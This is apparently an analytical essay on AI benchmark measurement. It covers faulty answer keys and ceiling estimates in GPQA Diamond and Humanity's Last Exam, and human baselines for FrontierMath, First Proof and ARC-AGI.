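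The match is suggestive, but the questions that Astra misses may not be the same seven. The count of seven is also uncertain. The specialists did not answer the questions from scratch but reviewed solutions that GPT-4 had drafted from the writers' explanations. It is easier to accept a plausible solution than to reach a different one independently, so they may have missed some wrong answer keys. In three further cases, they would confirm only that GPT-4's draft had added no errors, not that the original explanation was correct. On the other hand, when a specialist disagreed with a writer, the writer was not necessarily wrong.

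Models' answers provide another check. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the answers of 114 models to look for wrong keys in seven benchmarks, including Diamond. Their approach resembles the flagging method that Truong and colleagues applied to MMLU, but with a more flexible curve than the Rasch model. The probability that a model of ability θ matches the key on a question is

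c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, c is the score of very weak models, which may be guessing, and d is the probability that an extremely able model matches the key. Land and Bikel fit the curve to each question twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0. If the curve fits better with d at 0, stronger models choose the keyed answer less often than weaker ones, and the key may be wrong.

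Land and Bikel could fit 165 of the Diamond questions, after dropping those on which the models' answers were unanimous or had no clear favourite. On six of the 165, stronger models converge on an answer that the key marks as wrong. If all six keys are faulty, the ceiling is 97%, but Land and Bikel do not judge whether they are, because that would take expertise in each field. Another AI model, GPT-5.4, judged that 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions across all seven benchmarks had wrong keys, but the calculation assumed that every GPQA key was right.

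The six questions may overlap with the seven that Recchia and colleagues marked. If they don't, and all 13 keys are wrong, a solver who was always right would score 93.4%, about 3 points less than Astra. So either the two lists overlap, some of the suspicious keys are correct, or Astra gave the same wrong answers as some faulty keys.

Diamond can no longer separate the best models. On the Vals AI leaderboard of September 2026, the top 17 models score between 92.4% and 95.5%, a spread of six questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash ranks above Claude Fable 5.1, which costs more than ten times as much per word to run. With so few questions left to gain, a model can rise or fall several places depending on whether it matches the key on one or two questions whose answer keys are doubtful.

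Vals AI also considers GPQA saturated and no longer runs it on new models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists it among its "legacy" evaluations. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by thezvi, lists nine benchmarks from the launch charts for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, and GPQA is not among them.

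## Humanity's Last Exam: errors in the answer key

By late 2024, the best models were scoring around 90% on MMLU and had outscored one group of experts on GPQA. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with training data, responded with a harder test called Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). Phan, Gatti and colleagues introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), and *Nature* published a later version of the paper in 2026 as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*.

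HLE has 2,500 public questions in more than a hundred subjects, and 41% of the questions are in mathematics. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Another asks which syllables in a verse of Psalm 104 are closed, based on recent research into how medieval scholars pronounced Hebrew. About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice, with five or more options. The rest need a short exact answer, which OpenAI's o3-mini model compares with the key. Scale AI notes that a different judge could change the marks slightly in borderline cases, such as when it is unclear how precise a number has to be.

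### How the organisers chose the questions

Nearly 1,000 specialists from 50 countries wrote the questions. Most were professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. The organisers paid $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, a total of $500,000. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

Writers first had to try their questions on several leading models. A question with an exact answer went forward only if every model failed, while a multiple-choice question could go forward even if one model answered correctly, since it might have guessed. Writers made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this test.

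Reviewers with graduate degrees then commented on the questions, and the writers refined them. That left about 6,000 candidates, from which organisers and expert reviewers picked the final set. Scale AI said the first public release had 3,000 questions, 500 more than the current version. The organisers also keep a private set to check whether models do better on questions whose answers are public.

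Phan and colleagues acknowledge that HLE's reviewers did not have to verify a question writer's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes. Many questions would take a specialist far longer to check, so their answers in the key often depended on the writer being right.

### No expert baseline

Neither version of the paper gives a human score in its main text. Students worked through a sample of questions in full during an audit meant to find faulty ones. This work could also have produced a rough human baseline.

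The *Nature* version still says the models' low scores show a marked gap between AI and human experts. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%, but these scores are poor evidence of a gap because the organisers had removed questions that leading models could answer. The paper concedes that the low scores are partly by design, and says that models scored above zero partly because their answers vary between runs. If the organisers had kept only questions that experts failed, the experts would have scored badly, much as the human reviewers did on LongBench v2's hard questions.

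Some websites nevertheless give expert baselines for HLE. These baselines conflict, and one of them, about 74%, has no clear source in any test of people. It may be a garbled version of another statistic. Thompson (2024), *Mapping IQ, MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GPQA, HLE*, a web page with updates up to 2026, includes two figures that could be the source. One is the estimated 74% of GPQA questions that have an uncontroversially correct answer, and the other is the 74.4% of HLE questions that a team at Alibaba did not accept as released. Neither is a human score, and nobody can calculate a model's percentage of baseline on HLE without a human score.

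### Why keeping what models fail concentrates errors

A model can fail a question because the question is hard or because the answer key is wrong. One HLE question asked where the damage was in a patient with a complete palsy of the oculomotor nerve, which moves the eye. The answer key gave the reticular formation, but the correct answer is the midbrain, where the nerve originates. A model that knew basic neuroanatomy would have been marked wrong, and the question's writer would have taken that as a sign that the question was hard enough.

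Let e be the share of submitted questions with a wrong key, and f the share of sound questions that the models fail. If questions with a wrong key always pass the filter, the share of wrong keys among the questions that pass is

e / (e + (1 − e)f)

If 5% of submissions have a wrong key and models fail 20% of the rest, then 5% of all submissions pass the filter because of a wrong key and 19% pass because they are hard. Questions with wrong keys therefore make up 0.05/0.24, or about 21%, of those that pass, which is about four times their share of submissions.

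The 5% and 20% are only illustrative, but HLE's own numbers point the same way. About 19% of the attempts stumped the models. At that pass rate, wrong keys in just 3% of attempts would be enough to produce an error rate of about 16% among the questions sent to reviewers. (An attempt isn't quite the same as a question, since a writer could change a question and try again.)

The calculation could overstate the share of wrong keys for two reasons. It assumes that models never match a wrong key, but they sometimes do, by luck or because they share the writer's misconception. If they matched one wrong key in five, the 21% would fall to 17%. The calculation also ignores the human review. If reviewers caught half of the wrong keys and rejected no sound questions, the share would be about 12%.

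As models improve, a larger share of the questions that pass this filter will have wrong keys. If models fail only 5% of sound questions, and 5% of submissions still have a wrong key, about half of the questions that pass will have a wrong key. A benchmark team that uses this filter with today's models therefore needs to check questions much more carefully than HLE's organisers did.

GPQA's Diamond rule worked in nearly the opposite way, by favouring questions on which specialists agreed with the key.

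### Audits of the key

Phan and colleagues audited two samples of 200 questions and estimated that experts disagree with the answer key on 15.4% of the public set. A sample of that size gives a standard error of about 2.6 points, so the true rate of disagreement could easily be anywhere from 10% to 20%. A disagreement doesn't prove that the key is wrong, because the auditor may be mistaken.

In July 2025, FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for scientific research, published a more critical review. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the review covered the 321 chemistry and biology questions without images, using independent specialists and an agent that searches the scientific literature. FutureHouse concluded that published research directly contradicted 29% of the answers, with a margin of error of 3.7 points. Research supported about half,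 and the other fifth were "nuanced", meaning that the right answer depended on assumptions or opinions.

One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The answer key gives oganesson, an artificial element. FutureHouse objected that scientists have made only about five atoms of it, that it is probably a solid, and that some chemists doubt it counts as noble. It blamed questions like this on the incentive to write questions that models can't answer. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of chemistry and biology questions that had passed its checks, as reported in The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

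HLE's organisers responded by reviewing biology, chemistry and health questions themselves and found disagreement on about 18%. They said the rate would rise to 25% if one dissenting reviewer were enough to flag a question, a rule they considered close to FutureHouse's method. If so, the choice of rule accounts for 7 of the 11 points between the two teams' estimates. Neither rule is clearly better. Flagging a question on one dissent counts some reviewers' mistakes as errors in the key, but requiring more agreement misses errors that only one reviewer knew enough to spot.

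The largest audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists checked each question, answer and explanation, and several AI models made eight attempts at each question. Staff experts at Alibaba then made the final decisions, accepting 668 questions as released, repairing 1,143, and leaving 689 as uncertain.

Fewer than 1,143 keys were wrong, because the repaired group includes questions where only the explanation was faulty, which does not affect scores. The team also deliberately set a strict standard, and did not accept a question just because nobody had found a fault in it.

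The share of questions whose wording or answer changed can be estimated from the models' scores. After the repairs, Google's Gemini 3 Pro gained 7.8 points on the whole text-only set and 29.9 points on the changed questions. If the whole gain came from the changed questions, they make up 7.8/29.9, or 26%, of the set. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other six models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two.

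The repaired questions are easier for weaker models than the unchanged ones. xAI's Grok 4.1 scored 43% on the repaired questions but, by the same arithmetic, only about 24% on the unchanged ones. This fits the account of the filter above, in which an easy question could get into HLE only if its key was wrong.

Another possible explanation is that the new keys lean towards answers that models tend to give. Zhai and colleagues used models to propose repairs and showed at least one of them earlier AI answers, although human experts had the final say. The unchanged questions also include the uncertain ones, some of which presumably have wrong keys that lower scores.

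The organisers have since launched HLE-Rolling, a version they update with corrections and new questions. In September 2026, they released HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 80.2% on HLE-Diamond, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra at 72.2%.

### Scores above an estimated ceiling

Thompson puts HLE's ceiling at about 51% and describes the benchmark as close to saturation in December 2025, when OpenAI reported 50% for GPT-5.2. Reported scores have since risen well above that estimate, with 61.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 on the text-only questions and 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1 with tools.

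A model could score above an estimated answer-key ceiling in at least three ways. The estimate may be too low, the model may make the same mistakes as the question writers, or the answers may have leaked into its training data or search results.

The 51% ceiling was almost certainly too low. FutureHouse found that research supported 51% of the answers, and using that figure as a ceiling assumes that a perfect solver would miss every question with a nuanced answer as well as every one with a contradicted answer. But a good solver can often tell which assumptions a question writer had in mind. If a perfect solver missed only the questions with contradicted answers, the same review would give a ceiling of 71%.

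Thompson also applies a result from chemistry and biology to the whole exam, which may matter less than it seems. Among the questions that Zhai and colleagues did not accept as released, reviewers judged 37% of the mathematics answers wrong, close to the 38% in biology and medicine. They couldn't decide on most of the answers in physics, engineering and the humanities.

The audits imply very different ceilings, depending on which questions count as lost:

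| Questions a perfect solver is assumed to lose | Share of questions | Implied ceiling |
|---|---:|---:|
| Those where experts disagree with the key (Phan and colleagues) | 15% | 85% |
| Those with a changed wording or answer (Zhai and colleagues) | about 26% | 74% |
| Those that research contradicts (FutureHouse, chemistry and biology) | 29% | 71% |
| Those with a changed wording or answer, plus half of the uncertain ones (Zhai and colleagues) | about 40% | 60% |
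| Those that research contradicts, plus the nuanced ones (FutureHouse) | 49% | 51% |
| All those not accepted as released (an earlier count by Zhai and colleagues) | 74% | 26% |

Thompson lists the 26% as an alternative ceiling, but five of the seven models in the *HLE-Verified* results had already scored above it on the original questions. The most plausible ceilings are between 60% and 85%. Opus 5.5's 61.4% is near the bottom of this range, so the model could have reached it without copying errors in the answer key. With a ceiling of 74%, it could do so by getting 83% of the sound questions right and missing all the others. That is believable for a late-2026 model, given that Fable 5.2 scored 80.2% on HLE-Diamond.

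Copied errors or leaks could still have added a few points. Researchers could check this by looking at questions whose original key is definitely wrong. A model that works out its answers should rarely agree with such a key, but a model that has memorised the key or shares the writers' misconceptions would agree often. Comparing the public and private sets would then separate these two causes, because shared misconceptions should help about equally on both sets, whereas memorised answers would help only on the public one.

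On the questions whose wording or answer Zhai and colleagues changed, seven older models matched the original key between 8% and 20% of the time, and the corrected key between 43% and 52%. The matches with the original key overstate how often models repeat its errors, because in some of these questions only the wording was faulty and the original answer was right. The changed questions make up about 26% of the set, so matching the original key on them added at most 5 points to any model's score.

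Newer models could behave differently, especially since HLE's questions and answers have been public since January 2025. The *Nature* version lists models released after that date separately for this reason. Scores with tools, such as Fable 5.1's 65.0%, are even harder to interpret, because a model that can search the web may find a discussion of the question it is answering. It may also find a research paper that answers the question, which is a legitimate use of search.

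The Stanford AIMS Lab publishes question-by-question results for many models on 1,792 HLE questions, although 61% of the table is empty. Researchers could compare these results with the list of repaired questions to see whether newer models give the wrong answers in the original key more often than older ones. If the rate has stayed low, leaks probably explain little of the rise in scores.

### Which experts would set a ceiling?

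The answer-key ceiling depends only on the questions and the key, while a human ceiling also depends on who answers. HLE covers so many subjects that the choice of people could move the human score from near zero to near the maximum.

A scholar who knew one of HLE's hundred or more subjects perfectly and nothing about the others would get about 1% of the marks from her own subject. Guessing on the multiple-choice questions would add at most 4.8%, bringing her total to under 6%. A real scholar would know something about neighbouring fields and do a little better, but she might still score below o1's 8.0%. By this standard, AI had already overtaken the individual expert when HLE came out, even though the exam's organisers presented the scores as far below expert level.

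At the other extreme, all the question writers could take the exam together. For every question, at least one of them would believe they knew the answer, so the any-of-k score would be close to 100% by the original key. Like the any-of-two score on GPQA Diamond, this would only reflect how the organisers built the test.

A more useful baseline would come from specialists who answer new questions in their own field, as on MMMU and GPQA. But a field can be defined broadly or narrowly. Most biologists have never studied the tail muscles of hummingbirds and would probably fail the question about tendons unless they had time to look it up. An expert on bird anatomy might answer it in a minute. A team that assigned questions by broad subject would get a much lower human score than one that found the closest specialist for each question, and both could call the result an expert baseline.

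Researchers could measure how much the choice of expert affects human scores at a reasonable cost. They could give each of 400 randomly chosen questions to two specialists, one chosen by broad subject and the other by exact topic, for an hour each, and compare the two groups' scores. At about $100 an hour, roughly what GPQA paid, this would cost $80,000, or about a sixth of HLE's prize money. Each group's score would have a standard error of at most 2.5 points.

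## FrontierMath: mathematicians tested in teams

Unlike HLE, the older benchmark MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from American high-school mathematics competitions, comes with human scores, though from only a few people. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) reports that a computer science PhD student who didn't especially like mathematics scored about 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%.

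Both figures come from the same 20 problems, which Hendrycks and colleagues drew at random from the 5,000 test problems and gave to six university students. The students had one hour and had to calculate by hand. They solved 8, 13, 14, 15, 18 and 18 problems. MATH problems range in difficulty from level 1 (easiest) to level 5, but the account of the human test doesn't include how many of the 20 came from each level. A random draw should roughly match the full test, though a few extra level-5 problems could easily lower a student's score by a mark or two.

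With so few problems, the standard error is 11 points for the 40% score and 7 points for the 90% score. The gold medallist, working at three minutes per problem, missed two because of small arithmetic slips, and would probably have scored close to 100% with more time or a calculator. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect that experts could in theory score close to 100%. The 90% is therefore a baseline for fast work by hand and understates the human ceiling.

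This mattered little in 2021, when the best model scored 6.9%, far below all six students, but it mattered more on FrontierMath, where a model and several teams of mathematicians finished within a few problems of each other.

### The competition at MIT

The research institute Epoch AI released FrontierMath in late 2024. It contains several hundred unpublished problems, and a typical one takes a researcher in the right field several hours. The answers are usually large integers or complicated expressions, so the chance of guessing one correctly is about zero. At launch, the best models solved 2%, according to Live Science's *Mathematicians devised novel problems to challenge advanced AIs' reasoning skills*. The article quotes Fields Medalist Terence Tao, who thought the only way to solve the problems in the near term, without a real expert in the field, was for someone like a graduate student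 in a related area to work with an AI and algebra software.

Epoch AI set out to measure a human baseline in March 2025. Its announcement, *FrontierMath competition*, offered $150 to every participant and a prize pool of $10,000. About forty people took part at MIT, in eight teams of four or five. They had to show evidence of exceptional ability, such as a PhD or a very strong record in undergraduate competitions. Each team had 4.5 hours for 23 problems. Participants could search the web and write code, but could not use generative AI or contact anyone outside their team.

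Epoch AI chose problems to suit the participants. Seven were "general" problems that a strong undergraduate could attempt, and sixteen were "advanced" problems in the participating experts' fields of topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory. Epoch AI acknowledges that this favoured the humans, but no mathematician knows as many fields as a language model does, and the organisers wanted to compare reasoning more than breadth of knowledge.

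Other conditions held the human scores down. A team of four or five had about 20 hours of working time between them, or a little under an hour per problem, for problems that typically take a specialist several hours. The scoring rules may also have reduced the number of problems they solved. Teams earned two points for an advanced problem and one for a general problem, plus an extra point for each field in which they solved anything. Teams competing for the prizes therefore had a reason to spend time on hard problems in several fields, while the published percentages count every problem equally.

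The teams each solved between three and six of the 23 problems (13% to 26%), with an average of 19%. Between them, the teams solved eight different problems, or 35%. OpenAI's o4-mini, at medium reasoning effort, solved five, or 22%. That was one fewer than the best team and less than one more than the average team.

Five out of 23 is weak evidence of a model's ability. For small samples, statisticians often use the Wilson interval, which for a share p of n problems is

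(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 5/23 and n = 23, the interval has its centre at 25.8% and extends 16.1 points either way, so it runs from about 10% to 42%. Both the average team's 19% and the combined 35% are well inside it.

Comparing the answers problem by problem is fairer because the model and the teams faced the same problems. The teams together solved three that the model missed, and the model solved none that every team missed. If a coin toss decided each of those three differences, all three would favour the same side one time in four, so even the teams' combined lead could be luck.

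### Eight attempts against one

The 35% is an any-of-eight score. It gives people eight attempts at every problem, while o4-mini had one. If a team has probability pᵢ of solving problem i, and the teams work independently, the expected any-of-k score is the average over all problems of

1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

If every problem were equally hard, with pᵢ = 0.19, eight teams would together solve 1 − 0.81⁸, or 81%, of the problems. They solved far fewer, only 8 of the 23, because they mostly solved the same ones. The teams gave about 35 correct answers to those eight problems, so on average four or five teams solved each one. No team solved the other 15. The best single team solved six problems, and the other seven teams added only two more.

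Models gain from repeated attempts too. For Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), the institute ran OpenAI's GPT-5 on the benchmark 32 times and also graded 16 runs by ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that could search the web. The table gives the share of problems solved at least once:

| Attempts | GPT-5 | ChatGPT Agent |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 29% | 27% |
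| 2 | 35% | 34% |
| 4 | 39% | 40% |
| 8 | 43% | 45% |
| 16 | 45% | 49% |
| 32 | 46% | – |

Giving GPT-5 eight attempts raised its score by about half. A similar gain would have taken o4-mini from five competition problems to seven or eight, level with the eight human teams combined. This is only a guess, because o4-mini is a different model and the 23 problems were not typical of the benchmark. Even so, a fair comparison would match one team with one run, or eight teams with eight runs.

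Eight runs of one model are also less varied than eight teams with different training. Pooling runs from different models would be a closer match, but it may not add much. Together, Epoch AI's runs of all models solved 165 of 290 problems, or 57%, at least once. Epoch AI sorted the runs into six groups, mostly by model, and 140 of the 165 problems were solved by at least two groups.

The team average, by contrast, understates what humans can do, because none of the eight teams had a specialist in all four advanced fields. Every team therefore faced some problems that nobody on it was equipped to solve. Suppose a team would solve 20% of the problems in any field where it has a specialist and none elsewhere. With specialists in two of the four fields, it would score 10% on the advanced problems, half of what a complete team would get. Epoch AI concluded that the human score on the competition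 problems was probably between the two figures, at about 20% to 30%.

### From 23 problems to the full benchmark

The competition had a different mix of difficulty from FrontierMath as a whole, which then had three tiers. Research-level problems (Tier 3) made up 70% of the competition but 40% of the benchmark. Epoch AI therefore calculated a score for each tier and weighted the tiers as in the full benchmark. Its summary doesn't print the number of problems solved in each tier, but only one split fits its rounded percentages:

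| Tier | Competition problems | Share of full benchmark | Solved by at least one team | Solved by o4-mini |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 (undergraduate) | 4 | 20% | 4 | 1 |
| 2 (graduate) | 3 | 40% | 2 | 2 |
| 3 (research) | 16 | 40% | 2 | 2 |

The any-of-eight score then becomes

0.2 × 4/4 + 0.4 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 2/16 = 52%

and the same method raises the average team from 19% to about 30%. These two figures are the source of the human baseline of "30% to 50%" that Epoch AI proposed for FrontierMath.

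Epoch AI also doubted the method, because it could check the result for o4-mini. The same weights give the model

0.2 × 1/4 + 0.4 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 2/16 = 37%

but o4-mini had scored only 19% when Epoch AI ran it on the full benchmark. The reweighting had nearly doubled its score. One possible reason is that the Tier 1 and Tier 2 problems in the competition were easier than others in the same tiers. Another is chance, because 40% of the reweighted score depends on three Tier 2 problems. Each of them is worth 13 points. If one of the two that people solved had defeated everyone, the 52% would have been 38%.

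If the reweighting inflated the human scores as much as the model's, the baseline for the full benchmark would be about 16% for an average team and 27% for problems solved by at least one of the eight teams. The inflation could be larger for people, since Epoch AI chose the problems to suit them. But teams with more time would have done better. The range of 30% to 50% is therefore a rough guess that leaves out most of the uncertainty.

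o4-mini's percentage of baseline varies accordingly. On the competition problems it is 114% of the average team and 63% of the any-of-eight score. On the full benchmark, its measured 19% is 63% of the reweighted average and 37% of the reweighted any-of-eight score.

The split by tier also limits how much the missing specialists could have mattered. Together, the teams solved only two of the 16 advanced problems. A complete team that matched the others' best work on those problems would have solved at most two more problems than the average team, for a score of about 28%. To do better, it would have had to solve a problem that no team solved. On the graduate and research problems, o4-mini solved everything that any team did, so the humans' combined lead came entirely from three undergraduate-level problems.

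### Errors in FrontierMath

According to Epoch AI, expert mathematicians reviewed every FrontierMath problem before release, and second reviews of a random sample found errors in about one problem in 20. Epoch AI put the error rate at 7% at launch and cautiously assumed 10% in October 2025.

The true error rate was several times higher. In a May 2026 notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags seemed valid. It released a corrected version on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 123 corrected problems in Tiers 1-3 and 12 in Tier 4, a set of exceptionally hard problems that the competition had not covered. Epoch AI removed another 12 problems, so it corrected or removed 147 of the original 350, or 42%.

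These errors change how to read the October 2025 results. By then, models had solved 57% of the problems at least once, and Epoch AI estimated that repeated runs would level off below 70%. With another 10% of problems assumed faulty, the remaining 20% seemed too hard for the models of the time. But if a third of the problems had fatal errors, the answer-key ceiling was only about 67%, and many of the problems that seemed too hard may have had wrong answers in the key.

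The human baseline has the same flaw. If the competition problems had fatal errors at the benchmark's overall rate, about eight of the 23 would have been faulty. The average team would then have solved 29% of the 15 sound problems and o4-mini 33%, while 53% would have been solved by at least one team. The comparison between people and the model would hardly change, because both lost marks on the same faulty problems. But a human baseline from the old version is too low to compare with a model's score on the new one.

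Epoch AI's pages on the corrected version mention no new human test, so the 2025 competition still appears to be the only measured baseline. Regrading the teams' original answers against the corrected key would be an easy way to improve that baseline. It would credit any correct answers that the old key had rejected, but it wouldn't make up for the time teams spent on problems with no valid answer.

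AI scores rose quickly. In May 2026, the system AI co-mathematician solved 23 of 48 problems (48%) on the original Tier 4, according to *AI co-mathematician* (2026). After the correction, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to a September 2026 report by QbitAI, a Chinese technology site. The two scores are not directly comparable because the update corrected or removed 19 of the 50 original problems, which means the old ceiling could have been as low as 62%.

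Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 43 problems in the corrected set, two of them public. Astra's score of 97.6% corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems, so the tier is saturated. The score also suggests that the corrected answer key has almost no errors, unless Astra makes the same mistakes as the problem writers.

OpenAI's links to the benchmark are a reason for some caution. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* discloses that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the questions, and can see the statements and solutions of all but 50. This does not show that OpenAI trained on them, but the test would be more convincing if no developer could see its questions.

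No one has measured a human baseline for Tier 4, so Astra's percentage of baseline is unknown. But the tier is harder than anything the human teams faced in 2025, and those teams would be unlikely to beat Astra under the competition's rules.

### Research problems

Beating teams that had less than an hour of working time per problem does not show that an AI can match mathematicians at research. FrontierMath scores also depend only on the final answer, while a research mathematician has to supply a proof that other specialists accept. Live Science reports that FrontierMath's creators found one problem whose answer could be guessed from a few simple simulations.

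First Proof, a project led by mathematicians, tests AI systems on this part of the job. Mathematicians contribute problems they have solved in their own research but not yet published. The first batch, in February 2026, was an informal trial. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that publicly available models confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two passed expert review.

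For the second batch, the organisers ran the tests themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how four AI systems each had 24 hours to work on ten problems without human help. Thirty specialists then refereed the proofs without knowing which system had written them. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a passing proof. The best single system was ProofCouncil, in which several AI models check and improve one another's work. It solved six or seven problems, depending on the source.

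In *Nature*, Castelvecchi (2026) covered the results of First Proof's second batch under the headline "Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test" and wrote that the models fell short of top mathematicians. But the human score was 100% by design, because the organisers accepted only problems that the contributors had already solved. The organisers had also tried the candidate problems on several leading models, which solved none of the final ten. The selection process in effect combined GPQA Diamond's filter for human success with HLE's filter for AI failure.

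The contributors also had far more time. Abouzaid and colleagues published their estimates:

- The authors of a problem in computability theory needed several days, though a referee thought that an expert in the right literature could do it in a few hours.
- Larry Guth, a geometer at MIT, spent about a third of his working time for two weeks on his.
- A group working on a randomly disturbed heat equation took four to five weeks, and needed people with different expertise.
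- Two mathematicians spent four to five months on a problem about lattices, which included work on the larger conjecture behind it.

These times poorly predicted which problems the AI systems could solve. One system solved the heat-equation problem by a new method that impressed the referees, while none made substantial progress on Guth's problem, which had taken less time. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems tended to be further from the published literature, and were not necessarily harder.

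A human baseline under the same conditions would require other mathematicians to attempt all ten problems in 24 hours. One mathematician would probably solve very few, since the problems come from ten different areas. Ten specialists, one per problem, would do better, but the contributors' estimates suggest that many would run out of time.

First Proof (2026) published the results of its third batch on 14 October. ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten new problems at a cost of $1,888, and GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven at a cost of $36. Every problem was solved by at least one system, so the any-of-five score was 100%. A system built on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, solved none.

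Both leading entries solved two more problems than in June, but the tests differed. Proofs could be up to 12 pages instead of eight, and wrong answers could now lose marks. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) advises against pooling the two batches into one success rate for this reason. Ten problems is also a small sample. The 95% Wilson interval is 60% to 98% for nine out of ten, and 40% to 89% for seven out of ten.

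Grading can matter as much as the problems. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that a system called Ansatz passed all ten problems in the second batch. However, it was an AI model that judged nine of the proofs complete, and the tenth was only a partial result. First Proof had also published the human solutions by then.

Correct proofs can still fall short of professional standards. In the second batch, several solutions to one problem copied phrases from an earlier paper line by line without citing it, which would count as plagiarism in a human submission. In the third batch, the referees found the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions averaged a negative score for how they were written.

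Results are very different on problems that nobody has solved. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 of the open questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Each AI system had a budget of $300 per problem and had to write its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Astra solved two of the problems, or 3%.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Human score |
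|---|---:|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4, corrected | 97.6% | not measured |
| First Proof, third batch | 70% | 100%, because contributors had solved every problem |
| FrontierMath Erdős | 3% | 0%, because every problem was open |

Astra scores lowest on the Erdős problems, which is also the test where it is furthest ahead of people. Each problem was hard enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal, so solving two of them for a few hundred dollars each is a considerable achievement. But mathematicians might also have solved some of the 68 if they had worked on them as intensively, so the human score of zero is no better a baseline than First Proof's 100%.

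OpenAI claims much more for models that it has not released. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that the company posted 722 manuscripts on 372 major problems in October 2026, and that mathematicians have yet to assess most of them. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes similar difficulties with OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem about fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the computer-checked version does not match the written paper, though Hansen thinks the checked version does solve the problem. If most of these results hold up, AI will have far surpassed research mathematicians at proving some kinds of theorem, and a baseline from an afternoon at MIT will be of little use for measuring the gap.

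All of these tests start from a question that a person has already chosen. *First Proof* (2026) describes answering such a question as the final and most clearly specified stage of research. *FrontierMath Erdős* notes that in much of mathematics, finding the right question is harder. It quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it much harder to discover the statements of crucial lemmas than to prove them. *First Proof* offers no concrete proposal for testing whether AI systems can come up with interesting conjectures or useful definitions, and no human baseline exists for that work.

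## ARC-AGI: puzzles chosen because people can solve them

Unlike FrontierMath's problems, which take years of training to attempt, the ARC-AGI puzzles test how well a person or a model can work out an unfamiliar rule without specialist knowledge or even language. Their human baselines therefore come from the general public. François Chollet introduced the first version in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit he co-founded, now runs the series and looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI.

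Each puzzle has a few examples, usually two to five. Each example shows a grid of coloured cells and the grid that results from applying a hidden rule to it. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell correct. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, describe a puzzle whose grid contains coloured rectangles with holes and other shapes with holes. The rectangles serve as a colour key. If the red rectangle has two holes, for instance, every shape with two holes has to become red. Solvers have to work this out from the examples alone.

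### Crowd workers and small panels

Human scores on the first version, ARC-AGI-1, range from 48% to 98%, depending on who took the test, which puzzles they saw and how many attempts they had. In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) tested 1,729 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk and assigned most of them five puzzles each. Participants earned $10, plus a possible $1 bonus, and had no time limit on any puzzle. They had three attempts at each puzzle and learned after each attempt whether it was right.

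| Puzzle set | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts | Solved by at least one person in three attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Training (easier) | 59.9% | 72.6% | 76.2% | 98.8% |
| Public evaluation | 47.8% | 60.2% | 64.2% | 98.8% |

If the participants who dropped out early had solved every puzzle they left unfinished, the training score would have been 77.2%. A crowd-worker score of 76% or 77% therefore refers to the training set, whose puzzles teach the format. Models' headline scores come from the harder evaluation sets, and the standard rules give them two attempts, as *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes. The human score in the table that is most comparable to those headline scores is 60.2%.

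Individual results varied widely around this average. On the evaluation set, 34% of participants solved every puzzle they tried and 17% solved none. If everyone had the same 64% chance on every puzzle, only 11% would solve five out of five and fewer than 1% would solve none. Dropouts who tried only one or two puzzles explain some of this variation, but many people were clearly much better than the average, and many others struggled or made little effort.

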